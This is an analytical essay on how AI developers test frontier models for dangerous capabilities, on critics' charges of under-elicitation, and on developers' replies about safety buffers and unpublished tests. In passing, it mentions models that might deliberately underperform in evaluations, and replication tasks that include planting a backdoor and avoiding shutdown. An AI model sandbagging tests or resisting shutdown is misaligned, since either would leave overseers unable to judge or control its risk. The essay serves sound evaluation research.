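# How AI developers have answered charges of weak capability elicitation

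## Capability elicitation, danger thresholds and what critics alleged

Capability elicitation means getting an AI model to show the most it can do on a task. Evaluators do this by rewording their instructions, giving the model tools, letting it try many times or training it further. It matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or automating AI research. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each adopted a policy that sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen a model's safeguards. Before releasing a new model, they test it, compare the results with the thresholds and publish their conclusion, usually in a system card (the report that accompanies a model, which Google calls a model card).

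Developers often conclude that a model has not reached the threshold, which is called a rule-out. Critics reply that the tests suffer from under-elicitation, meaning that they measure performance below what a capable user or attacker could get from the model. If the critics are right, a developer may release a model with weaker protection than its policy requires, and nobody will be able to tell from the published score.

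The dispute mostly concerns the companies that publish the most, because critics can recompute only the scores that developers publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares seven developers and lists more than ten biology and chemistry evaluations for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and none for DeepSeek's R1.

### From a test to a release decision

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, sets out the usual procedure in four steps. Evaluators first identify the ways a model could cause harm. They then design proxy tasks, which call for the same abilities without the harm, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer acts, for example by delaying the release until it has dealt with the risk.

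The proxy tasks are only as good as the threat model behind them. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind studied several high-impact cyber attacks, worked with experts to estimate what each stage had cost the attackers, and asked how much AI could reduce that cost.

Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes in unusual detail how the company compared test results with a danger threshold. The biological threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon. A model at that level would need "ASL-3" safeguards, which are stricter than the ASL-2 safeguards required for release below it. In one test, Anthropic gave participants 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards.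 Outside participants averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, and Anthropic's employees averaged 27% and 57%. Both groups' scores rose roughly 2.1-fold, below the 2.8-fold limit that Anthropic's threat analysis had set as acceptable.

Another test gave weaker evidence of safety. Claude scored 69.7% on a chain of 13 subtasks that approximates acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic would have ruled out the danger below 50% and ruled it in above 80%, so the result was inconclusive. The company considered both tests and the opinions of outside experts who had probed the model, judged the model still far enough from the threshold, and released it with ASL-2 safeguards.

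So the verdict was a judgement based on several results, and the damage a weak test could do depended on how much weight it carried. A poor set-up that holds a model back on medium tasks can also keep evaluators from seeing how it does on hard ones. Anthropic reserved its hardest hacking challenges for models that had succeeded broadly on the medium ones, or that experts considered a significant advance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 4 of 13 medium challenges, and Anthropic did not run the hardest set.

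### Why a score is only a lower bound

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or it may have lacked a tool, put its answer in the wrong format, refused, or stopped early. Real users run into the same obstacles and find ways around them.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for the ability to work autonomously, has done much to make elicitation routine. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) defines elicitation as modifying the scaffolding around an agent to give it the best chance at the tasks. (A scaffold is software around a model that supplies tools, memory and repeated steps.) In its guidelines for evaluators, METR (2024) recommended using the highest-performing version of the model and scaffold, then sorting the remaining failures by how easily further elicitation would remove them. In the Claude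 3.7 Sonnet card, Anthropic reported that the model tended to underperform on simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines because it declared itself finished after extracting only part of the data. That failure looks quite easy to remove, since an attacker who noticed it could tell the model to continue.

Such fixes can raise scores substantially, as they did on CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests that Meta published in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo originally exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of memory error. Project Naptime, an effort by Google security researchers, then gave the same model a better scaffold without retraining it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that the model's score rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

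Barnett and Thiergart conclude from cases like this one that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's ability but not upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell when elicitation has brought out everything the model can do. This seems logically right, but, as they acknowledge, it matters less in practice for some dangers than for others. To assess misuse, evaluators only need to get more out of the model than an attacker would, and they have the advantage of being able to use a version without safety training and train it further on the dangerous task. A low score after such effort is real evidence about what amateurs could do. It is weaker evidence about what a hostile state could do, and weaker still if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and can work on it without limits. The problem is even worse for a model acting on its own,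 because it might use abilities that its evaluators never found, or deliberately underperform in tests.

A low score is about as trustworthy as the elicitation effort behind it. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's test score and the score it would get with better elicitation. METR made a rough estimate of this gap by measuring how much its own elicitation improvements raised performance on a separate set of tasks. It warns that these tasks may be too closely suited to agents built on GPT-4, which would exaggerate the effect.

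### What repeated attempts do to a score

Allowing more attempts is the easiest form of elicitation to quantify. Suppose a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent try. It fails all *k* tries with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model that solves a task 20% of the time has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts.

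| Success rate on one attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99% |

Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 is the average success rate on single attempts.

The formula holds for a single task but misleads when applied to a benchmark average. A model might average 20% because it has a one-in-five chance of solving each task, in which case ten attempts raise its score to 89%. Or it might always solve the same fifth of the tasks and never the rest, in which case its score stays at 20% however many attempts it gets. Real models fall somewhere between, and readers cannot tell where from a published average.

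Pass@10 is also a more natural measure for hacking and machine learning than for biology, because success is easier to recognise in those fields. Someone breaking into a server knows at once which attempt worked, and someone optimising a program can time each version and keep the fastest. A novice with ten different plans for growing a virus has no easy way to pick out the good one.

The choice of scoring rule can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. One test asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write a program that removes near-duplicate entries from a file, and Anthropic set the threshold for concern at success in 20% of trials. The model succeeded in 4 of 30 trials, about 13%, which Anthropic described as below but close to the threshold. At that rate, a user who made ten independent tries would get at least one working program about 76% of the time.

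### The review of June 2025

Zach Stein-Perlman published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* on his website, AI Lab Watch, in June 2025. He argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were underestimating their models' capabilities and failing to explain why their results implied safety.

His main example comes from RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks that METR designed to take a human expert several hours. Anthropic ran four of them. A score of 0 matches the working but mediocre solution the model is given at the start, and 1 matches an expert's solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24. Its predecessor, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that many people call Sonnet 3.6, scored 0.21, but METR had earlier got 0.51 from it on the same four tasks. The difference between METR's and Anthropic's results for Sonnet 3.6 was therefore 0.30, ten times the difference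 between the two models in Anthropic's tests.

Taken at face value, this means Anthropic's score reflected its set-up far more than its models' progress. Anthropic had anticipated the comparison in the system card, writing that "internal infrastructural differences" made its scores "not directly comparable to METR's reported scores" and that it aimed to reduce those differences later. It also described the small gain from one Claude model to the next as within the noise. It did not give METR's figure or estimate how much of the discrepancy came from weaker elicitation.

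Stein-Perlman thought it should have done both. In an earlier post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, he called the remark an obfuscation, but added that METR's way of reporting results looked complicated and that he had not investigated it. METR usually gives an agent a total time budget, divides it into separate runs and keeps the best result, whereas Anthropic reported an average. Some of the 0.30 may therefore come from how the two organisations reported results. Repeated attempts are a form of elicitation, so the gap is still an elicitation gap in the broad sense. But it does not show that METR had better prompts or tools, because the published figures do not separate their effect from that of repeated attempts.

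Changing only how attempts are counted can produce an even larger jump. According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind first reported a RE-Bench score of about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then recalculated it as about 0.72 to allow for multiple attempts. The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives 0.73 and notes that Google had recalculated the result "using METR's methodology". Although the score rose nearly fivefold, the verdict did not change, nor did much of the surrounding text, in which Google still put the model's average at roughly 10–30% of human expert performance.

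Both numbers can be right, since a model whose typical run is poor may still have an excellent best run. Google ruled out a large speed-up of AI research partly because the model's median performance was poor compared with experts'. But where a computer can score the results, a laboratory trying to speed up its research would launch many runs and keep the best ones, so the higher number is the better guide to the danger. The median is more informative for open-ended research, where someone has to read and judge every attempt.

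Stein-Perlman objected more generally to OpenAI and Anthropic giving models a single attempt at AI research tasks. Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, reasoning that someone could probably improve a model with a 10% success rate without much trouble. By 2025 it was averaging single attempts on its software engineering test, while its hacking tests in the same system card allowed up to 30. There may be a good reason for the difference. Stein-Perlman wrote in the earlier post that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagreed with him about single attempts, but he could not yet reproduce that person's argument, and the system card gives no argument for them.

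The review also covers Meta's hacking tests, on which others had raised scores from 5% to 100%. AI Lab Watch agrees with Meta that the model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, but says the test results did not support that conclusion.

Stein-Perlman described his examples of poor elicitation as cherry-picked, because there was too little public information for a systematic analysis. The examples show that some tests understated models' capabilities, in some cases by a wide margin, but not how common the problem was. They are therefore not enough to support his broader statement that reported capabilities are "substantially—sometimes massively—weaker" than true ones.

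### Weak elicitation and unexplained verdicts

The review makes two complaints, which people who cite it tend to conflate. The first is that elicitation is weak, so the scores are too low. The second is that developers do not say what result would change their verdict, so readers cannot tell what any score implies.

The complaint about OpenAI's biology tests of its o3 model is almost entirely that the verdict was unexplained. OpenAI reported four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. According to AI Lab Watch, o3 did well on one test where scores were nearing the maximum, and matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would cross its threshold, but did not explain how it knew they had not already crossed it. Better elicitation would not settle this,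 because the scores were already high and OpenAI had not explained how they related to danger.

Both complaints apply to RE-Bench. Anthropic probably would not have changed its verdict on Claude 3.7 Sonnet even if it had matched METR's methods and published a score of 0.51 or more. It named no RE-Bench score that would count as dangerous, noting only that 1 stood for an expert. Its clearest threshold for AI research was solving, on average, more than half of a set of 42 software problems, each estimated to take an engineer more than an hour. Claude solved 9.65. The under-elicitation on RE-Bench may have been severe without affecting the decision, but outsiders have to guess because Anthropic did not say how much each test contributed.

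Google's recalculated score is similarly hard to interpret because Google did not publish the threshold it compared the score with. In the Gemini card, Google said that it sets its internal alert thresholds well below the level of real danger and that the model had not reached the one for AI research. Readers could see the score change from 0.15 to 0.73, but not how close either number was to the threshold for action.

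The remedies also differ in expense. Stein-Perlman thought it should be easy to explain how to interpret the results and what would change the company's mind. Better elicitation takes staff and computing time, and he conceded that it was more expensive. Task-specific fine-tuning, which critics also accuse developers of neglecting, is especially so. It means giving a test copy extra training to show how far someone could push it on one dangerous ability. A good reason for limited testing therefore does not excuse a developer from explaining its verdict.

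### Four replies and three tests

Developers have offered four main defences. The first is that they set their thresholds conservatively, so a model triggers action before it becomes dangerous even if tests somewhat underestimate its capabilities. The second is that they, or governments working with them, run stronger tests whose details they cannot publish without helping people who want to cause harm. The third is that fuller testing would take more time and money than a release schedule allows. The fourth is that where they have already switched on strong safeguards as a precaution, it matters less whether the model has reached the threshold.

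Most of these are rationales that developers have given in policies, system cards and comments to the press, often for some other purpose and sometimes before the criticism appeared. Few respond directly to a critic, so treating them as a defence against the charge of under-elicitation takes some reconstruction. It is reasonable to ask how well each would work as a defence, but unfair to blame a company if a rationale it never offered as a rebuttal falls short.

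Three tests help in judging a developer's reply. The first is whether the reply is true, for instance whether the threshold is in fact conservative or the secret test exists. The second is whether it supports the verdict that the model is below the threshold, since a true statement about costs or safeguards may not. The third is whether an outsider can check it. Practice on this point has changed since 2025. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with automated AI research, so an outside organisation could examine the argument as well as the scores.

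Anthropic's remark that its RE-Bench scores were not comparable with METR's, though made months before the review, shows that an answer can meet one of the tests without meeting the others. The remark was very likely true, since the two organisations used different infrastructure and reported their results differently. But it did little to support the verdict. If the scores are not comparable, METR's 0.51 does not prove that Anthropic tested badly, but nothing shows that Anthropic's 0.24 was close to the most the model could do. Nobody outside Anthropic could work out from the system card alone how much of the gap the infrastructure explained. Google had attached almost the same disclaimer to its own RE-Bench results, but then recalculated them by METR's method anyway.

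## The reply that thresholds are conservative and leave a safety buffer

A developer can release a model safely without knowing exactly what it can do, as long as it strengthens the safeguards before the model becomes dangerous. If the developer acts at a test score well below the level it considers dangerous, it will still act in time even if the test somewhat underestimates the model's abilities. The gap between that score and the dangerous level is the safety buffer.

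Developers who give this reply accept the critics' main theoretical point. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which links a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs, Anthropic (2023) accepted that nobody could yet put a true upper limit on what a model can do. A developer with a large enough buffer doesn't need to know that limit, because it only has to show that its tests miss less of the model's ability than the buffer allows for.

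A buffer also justifies using simple tests while models are weak. Anthropic planned to start with tests such as multiple-choice questions and to run thorough ones only if a model did well. In 2024, a year before his critical review, Stein-Perlman agreed that easier tests or weak elicitation are fine if the developer will be running the full test properly by the time a model reaches a danger threshold. But he thought developers have to use basic techniques whatever their buffer, because methods such as fine-tuning, simple tools and letting the model reason in writing can raise scores so much. He warned that even the difference between decent and excellent elicitation can be large and hard to predict. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how far better elicitation could raise scores and whether the buffer is large enough to cover the increase.

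### How large the buffer has to be

Put the danger level *T* and the alert level *A* on the same scale, so that the buffer is *b* = *T* − *A*. Let *g* be the elicitation gap, and let *d* be the growth in the model's abilities before the next test, whether from further training or from better tools and prompts. A model that scores just under *A* triggers nothing. Its real ability is just under *A* + *g*, and by the next test it may approach *A* + *g* + *d*. The developer can be sure of acting in time only if

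*g* + *d* ≤ *b*.

Suppose that *T* is 0.80 and *A* is 0.50, so that *b* is 0.30. An elicitation gap of 0.10 leaves 0.20 for growth. A gap of 0.30, the size of the difference between METR's and Anthropic's RE-Bench results for the same Claude model, uses up the whole buffer. A model that scored 0.49 would really be at 0.79, and the slightest improvement before the next test could make it dangerous. (The thresholds here are invented.)

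The inequality covers the worst case, a model that scores just below the alert, so the verdict on a particular model can be sound even if the developer's policy fails this test. For a model that scored *s*, *s* + *g* + *d* must be at most *T*. In the example, a score of 0.10 leaves 0.70 for the gap and growth together.

*T* is also somewhat uncertain, because it is an expert's estimate of the score on a proxy task at which real harm becomes likely. If the true danger level in the example were 0.65, the buffer would be half as large as assumed.

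### Anthropic's sixfold margin

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer, meaning that its tests should trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training a model would have taken without any improvements in training methods. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

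A model just below the alert could grow fourfold before the next test, reducing the sixfold buffer to a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4). In that worst case, an elicitation gap equivalent to more than a 1.5-fold increase in training compute would exhaust the buffer. Anthropic also meant the remainder to let training continue during evaluations, which is why it had made the buffer larger than the testing interval.

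Anthropic did not intend the buffer to excuse poor elicitation. It committed to testing with techniques close to its best. It also defined an ASL-3 model as one that could reach a dangerous ability either immediately or with post-training techniques costing less than 1% of the training budget, so the danger level already included a good deal of elicitation.

The policy also included a plan in case elicitation failed. If Anthropic learned that it had under-elicited a deployed model and that the model could do the dangerous tasks, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. In an emergency it would quickly add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers, and afterwards carry out a post-mortem and change its policy. Anthropic expected that "given the safety buffer, de-deployment should not be necessary" in most cases.

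This clause is candid about the possibility that the tests were wrong. But it works only if somebody discovers the mistake, and it relies on a buffer that capability growth between tests may already have used up.

An elicitation gap could easily have been worth more than 1.5 times the training compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including tools, scaffolds, better prompts and ways of choosing among several answers. It converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to improve performance by the same amount. Most techniques were worth more than 5 times the training compute, and some more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

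So an evaluator who missed one typical technique could use up nearly all of a sixfold buffer, and one who missed one of the strongest could miss a gain more than three times the size of the buffer. But only techniques that the evaluators leave out count towards *g*, and Anthropic had promised to use most of these kinds of technique. The gains also come from different tasks, so multiplying them together would be a mistake. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the models they covered are several generations old.

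The gap may have narrowed since then. Developers now use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, to build in many abilities that users once had to add, such as long reasoning and tool use. This should help most in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. There is less reason to expect it to help with laboratory biology, where checking an answer may take weeks.

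A later estimate comes from Anthropic's October 2024 revision of the RSP, in which Anthropic informally put the contribution of post-training improvements at a factor of 3 per year. Stein-Perlman suspected in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) that this was too high. The figure describes how fast techniques improve, which is *d*, not how much a particular test missed.

In the same revision, Anthropic lengthened the interval for post-training improvements from three months to six. It said that testing every three months had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. At a factor of 3 per year, post-training improvements amount to a factor of about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. Anthropic was in effect accepting a larger *d* in the hope of a smaller *g*. This seems a sensible trade while models are far from danger. Stein-Perlman thought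 six months was fine for the time being, but expected to be less comfortable with it once models were closer to danger and progress was faster.

Anthropic estimated that computing power had grown 4.2-fold per year and algorithmic efficiency 2.8-fold. Multiplying these together, and by 3 for post-training gains, gives about 35-fold growth per year, or 5.9-fold in six months. If Anthropic had kept its sixfold buffer, six months of average progress would have used up almost all of it. The fourfold rule would not have forced an earlier test either, because it now excluded post-training gains, and the other two factors together come to only 3.4-fold in six months. These are averages for the world's most capable model from 2018 to 2024, so growth for a particular Claude model may have been slower or faster.

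Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes its safety margin in words. The company must show that a model is unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". The policy allows for the possibility that, in the months after testing, someone modifies the model through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products or steals and improves it. Anthropic says these effects are very difficult to estimate. This standard is easier to adapt than a sixfold buffer, but it gives outsiders no number to check.

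### Alerts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind sets its danger thresholds at "critical capability levels." METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve developers' policies, quotes its definition of such a level as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause severe harm along one of the main foreseeable paths. Google sets alert thresholds below these levels.

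Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered one of these alerts, the early warning for hacking, in 2025. Google said that revisions over the next few months might produce a model at the critical level. This is good evidence that the alerts are set low enough for a real model to trigger them before Google considers it dangerous. Stein-Perlman was less reassured, because the model had apparently triggered the alert by solving 4 of the 12 hardest challenges, and he expected that it could already do much better with a better scaffold and tools. Google's explanation covers a few months of growth (*d*), but not how much Google allowed for *g*.

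OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to the RSP, relies on indicative thresholds, which are scores on automated tests that OpenAI chooses in advance as signs that a model may have reached a dangerous level and that staff should look more closely. Because a model that reaches the threshold may already be at the dangerous level, there is a buffer only if OpenAI sets the score low, and OpenAI has not published the scores. The framework also has two danger levels. A model at "High" needs safeguards before release, while one at "Critical" also needs them during development. The High level gives early warning that a model is approaching Critical, but the framework has no comparable level below High.

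Some developers set capability thresholds but have no stated commitment to good elicitation. METR found thresholds in nine of the twelve policies and commitments on elicitation in seven. The two policies with thresholds but no elicitation commitment came from xAI and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. METR also singled out these two for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. For a company that compares a benchmark score with a fixed number, the buffer may be the only protection against under-elicitation.

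### When Anthropic admitted to a gap

In its revised policy of October 2024, Anthropic wrote that it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. Stein-Perlman responded in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, "I don't believe this." He pointed to Anthropic's report on Claude 3 Opus, whose evaluators expected that they had substantially under-elicited the model. They thought their prompts and scaffolds were probably far from optimal, especially in the tests for biological and similar weapons, and that their method of removing refusals might have damaged the model's abilities. Anthropic had also acknowledged in October that some tests lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts.

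A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which probes the company's own safety work, replied in the comments that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the model was so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take it across them.

In this exchange, a developer's employee gave the buffer reply directly to a critic, Stein-Perlman, who agreed that better elicitation was unlikely to have changed the result. The reply was therefore probably correct for Claude 3 Opus. But neither side estimated how much capability the tests had missed or how far the model was from the threshold, and the reply works only while models remain well below the threshold. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that the company could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had reached the biological threshold. The large margin in biology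 had disappeared a little over a year after the release of Claude 3 Opus.

The margin was wider for automated AI research. The lower of the two thresholds in Anthropic's 2025 policy is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic considers this ruled out if a model has not reached an earlier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. A model could reach that checkpoint and still be far from replacing a researcher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved less than half as many software problems as would have raised concern. The buffer reply is most convincing here, although how strong the evidence is depends on how Anthropic counted attempts.

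### Changes to thresholds and test rules

A buffer doesn't protect anyone if the developer raises the alert level as models approach it. Critics have accused Anthropic of something like this, with mixed success.

The best-known accusation concerned autonomous replication, a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and avoid shutdown. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic defined early signs of this ability as a 50% success rate on tasks in an appendix. The appendix listed five placeholder examples, including writing a simple computer worm and planting a backdoor in another model. Anthropic also called 50% a conservative figure, chosen to provide the safety buffer. The same number therefore both defined the dangerous level and served as the alert that was supposed to lie below it.

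In its report on Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic called a score of 50% on a set of five tasks a "yellow line". Stein-Perlman accused the company of turning a binding threshold into a mere warning. An Anthropic employee replied that the difference was only in terminology. Above the yellow line, Anthropic can no longer rule out that a model has reached the dangerous "red line", and crossing the yellow line should trigger the stronger safeguards.

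Another commenter checked the original policy and concluded that Anthropic had not clearly changed it. On this reading, the red line was 50% on the whole class of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and the five tasks were a sample of it. Stein-Perlman withdrew the accusation, apologised and corrected it wherever he had made it publicly.

The same commenter still thought it a bad yellow line, because tasks drawn from the same class are not clearly easier than the class as a whole. Luck also matters with only five tasks. A model that could pass 60% of such tasks would be over the red line, but it would pass two or fewer of the five about 32% of the time if results on the tasks are independent. The formula *g* + *d* ≤ *b* doesn't account for this chance error, so a test with few tasks needs a larger buffer.

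Anthropic openly changed its policy in October 2024. Under the 2023 policy, success on tasks of two to eight hours called for ASL-3 safeguards. Under the new policy, the ability to do a wide range of such tasks became a checkpoint that calls for further testing and for ASL-3 security to be in place or nearly so. The old danger level thus became an alert for a much higher one. A developer can widen a buffer by lowering the alert level *A* or by raising the danger level *T*, but raising *T* makes people safer only if the old danger level was needlessly strict. That may be true here, since a model that can complete an afternoon's programming work is not obviously catastrophic.

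Anthropic's decision to drop its 2023 plan to allow ten attempts at each task probably mattered more. Under that plan, a model with the same chance of success on every task would be expected to pass half of them once its success rate on single attempts reached about 7%. Under the averaging rule that Anthropic applied to software problems in 2025, the same model would need a 50% success rate. The tasks were different, so this comparison does not show exactly how far the alert moved, but the change of rule could by itself have removed most of the buffer.

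Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 9.65 out of 42, or 23%. Ten tries at each problem would raise its score to about 93%, far above the halfway mark, if the model had the same chance of solving every problem, but would not raise it at all if the model always solved the same ones.

The third case involves LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic wrote of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that it considered the test saturated, meaning that scores were too high for it to be useful, and no longer considered it "a valid rule-out evaluation". Anthropic still used LAB-Bench to test Claude 4. AI Lab Watch found that Anthropic did not mention its earlier judgement and stated only that the models were below the threshold.

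Anthropic may have kept the test for continuity and based its verdict on other tests. The question matters little for Opus 4, because Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway, but it matters more for Sonnet 4, which Anthropic judged to be below the biological threshold. AI Lab Watch accepted that some such decisions might be justified, but objected that the companies do not explain them.

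Test saturation is a general problem for safety buffers in biology. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk and clearly outperformed human experts on them. If a developer still considers a model safe after it beats experts on a test, the dangerous level of capability must be higher than the test can measure. The test then has no room for an alert threshold with a meaningful buffer above it, so the developer needs a harder test.

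### Whether anyone has measured the gap

A developer that relies on a buffer should have some idea how large *g* is. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic asked its staff to forecast how much widely available elicitation techniques would improve and how the model would do in the next round of tests. It described these forecasts as informal and hoped to make them reliable enough for judging risk. It counted post-training improvements in calendar months because it did not yet have a way to measure their effect. Such forecasts concern *d*, and a company could get them right without knowing what its latest test had missed.

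The closest thing to a published measurement from a developer is Google's recalculated RE-Bench score for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The increase shows that the number of attempts, one ingredient of *g*, can raise a score by more than half the distance between the starting solution's score and an expert's. Google presented the recalculation as a change of method and did not compare the result with a buffer. METR's rough estimate from its own elicitation improvements is closer to the evidence the reply needs, but METR is not a developer and was testing other companies' models.

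A developer could do the same at moderate cost by choosing a few tests near the alert level, spending far more effort on them than usual and publishing the difference in scores. This would give only a lower bound on *g*, since even the best team may miss something. But if the extra effort alone raised scores by at least as much as the buffer, the company would know that its ordinary tests could not justify ruling out the capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for risk reports and external review of them, and the reports would be a natural place to publish this figure.

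Without it, outsiders can only take a published score and calculate how far it would have to rise to overturn the verdict. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, better elicitation would have had to raise the score on software problems about 2.2-fold to reach the level of concern. Google's RE-Bench score rose nearly fivefold when Google changed only how it counted attempts.

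## The reply that stronger tests exist but cannot be published

Any such calculation assumes that the published score is the developer's best evidence. A developer may have run harder tests or elicited the model better in private, based its verdict on those results, and published only what it considered safe. Critics would then be attacking the weakest part of the evidence.

Private tests do exist. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said that the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes had tested o3 before its release. The US institute looked at hacking and biology, and the UK institute looked at those areas plus chemistry and autonomy. OpenAI said it reports outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant", and testers need its approval to publish pre-release results.

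### What publication could give away

Some test materials are infohazards, meaning that publishing them could help someone cause harm. A good test of biological risk concentrates on the steps where novices fail, so its questions reveal those steps. Its grading rubric lists what a correct answer must contain, so the rubric for a test of bioweapon planning would serve as a checklist for a sound plan. A transcript in which the model did well would be even more dangerous. In a hacking test, a model may find a flaw that the software's maker has not yet fixed, and publishing the transcript would then expose everyone who uses the software.

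Publishing a test also makes it less reliable, because the questions get into training data and a later model may recall the answers. This is a good reason to keep questions private, but it does little to answer a charge of under-elicitation, because contamination usually makes scores too high and the critics complain that they are too low. Privacy mostly protects a developer from false alarms. That still has some value for safety, since a developer that suspects contamination can dismiss a high score that reflects real capability.

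The trade-secret argument is about elicitation methods, because the prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning recipes that get the most out of a model in a test for dangerous capabilities can also make it a better product. Davidson and colleagues found that the gains can be large, so a competitor would want a good technique. An attacker might want it too, especially if it includes a way to stop the model from refusing.

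### What developers say they withhold

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to release key materials from its evaluations "with sensitive information removed". Anthropic (2025) then gave two reasons for removing text from a pilot report on sabotage risk, which is the risk that a model acting on its own initiative will contribute to a catastrophe. Some passages would directly increase the risk of misuse, and others would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. Anthropic repeated both reasons in its February 2026 report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6.

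These statements are about text in general, and neither mentions a hidden test with a higher score. In the biology section of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic removed details of its access controls, its bug bounty and its monitoring of criminal markets "for public safety considerations", but it still published a table of test scores, with thresholds beside several of them. That choice seems right, because an attacker can use a description of a safeguard's weak points but can do very little with a score.

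The pilot report does contain one clear case of a developer using unpublished evidence to rule out a capability. Anthropic gave METR extra documentation of how it had ruled out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a higher autonomy threshold, along with an internal team's report on that evidence. Anthropic described the documentation as "loosely-organized" and did not say that publishing it would be dangerous. The obstacle may have been the staff time needed to tidy it up.

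Some developers describe a test but leave out the result. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Google had done this repeatedly in its Gemini 3 Pro report. He also found several instances in Anthropic's much longer card for Claude Opus 4.5, though he had some sympathy with the reasons.

### Dangerous details and harmless ones

Whether secrecy is justified depends on what the developer keeps secret. The ratings below are rough, but the differences between the rows are large.

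| Material | Use to an attacker | Risk of spoiling the test | Value to a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, grading rubrics and the model's answers | High | High | Low |
| Prompts, scaffold code and fine-tuning recipes | Moderate | Low | High |
| Number of attempts, time limit, computing budget and tools | Low | Low | Low |
| Scores and human baselines | Low | Low | Low |
| Thresholds | Low | Low | Low |

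There are exceptions, such as a score for each stage of making a weapon, which would show an attacker where the model helps most. But the last three rows contain most of what an outsider needs to judge a rule-out, and the arguments for secrecy barely apply to them.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how much a developer can disclose about a secret test. Fable and Mythos are the same model with and without safeguards. One of the tests came from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. The model receives RNA sequences, each with a measurement of an unnamed property. It must predict the measurements for other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. The sequences and objectives are unpublished, so a model cannot have learned the answers in training.

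Anthropic nevertheless reported the settings. Each model had eight attempts, with a budget of two hours of tool use and one million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). Dyno had given the task to 57 people from the top of the field and told them to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Anthropic also named two results it would consider notable, an average above the 75th percentile of those people and an average above the best of them.

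None of this would help anyone design a virus, and it lets critics make specific objections, such as that a million tokens is too little for a problem that occupies a specialist for hours. Anthropic also ran a version in which the model had 24 hours and two million tokens, and could read eight earlier attempts by another Claude model, with their scores. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. Some of the gain presumably came from the feedback in those earlier attempts. Even so, Anthropic had published evidence that its basic set-up did not bring out everything the model could do, without revealing any sequences.

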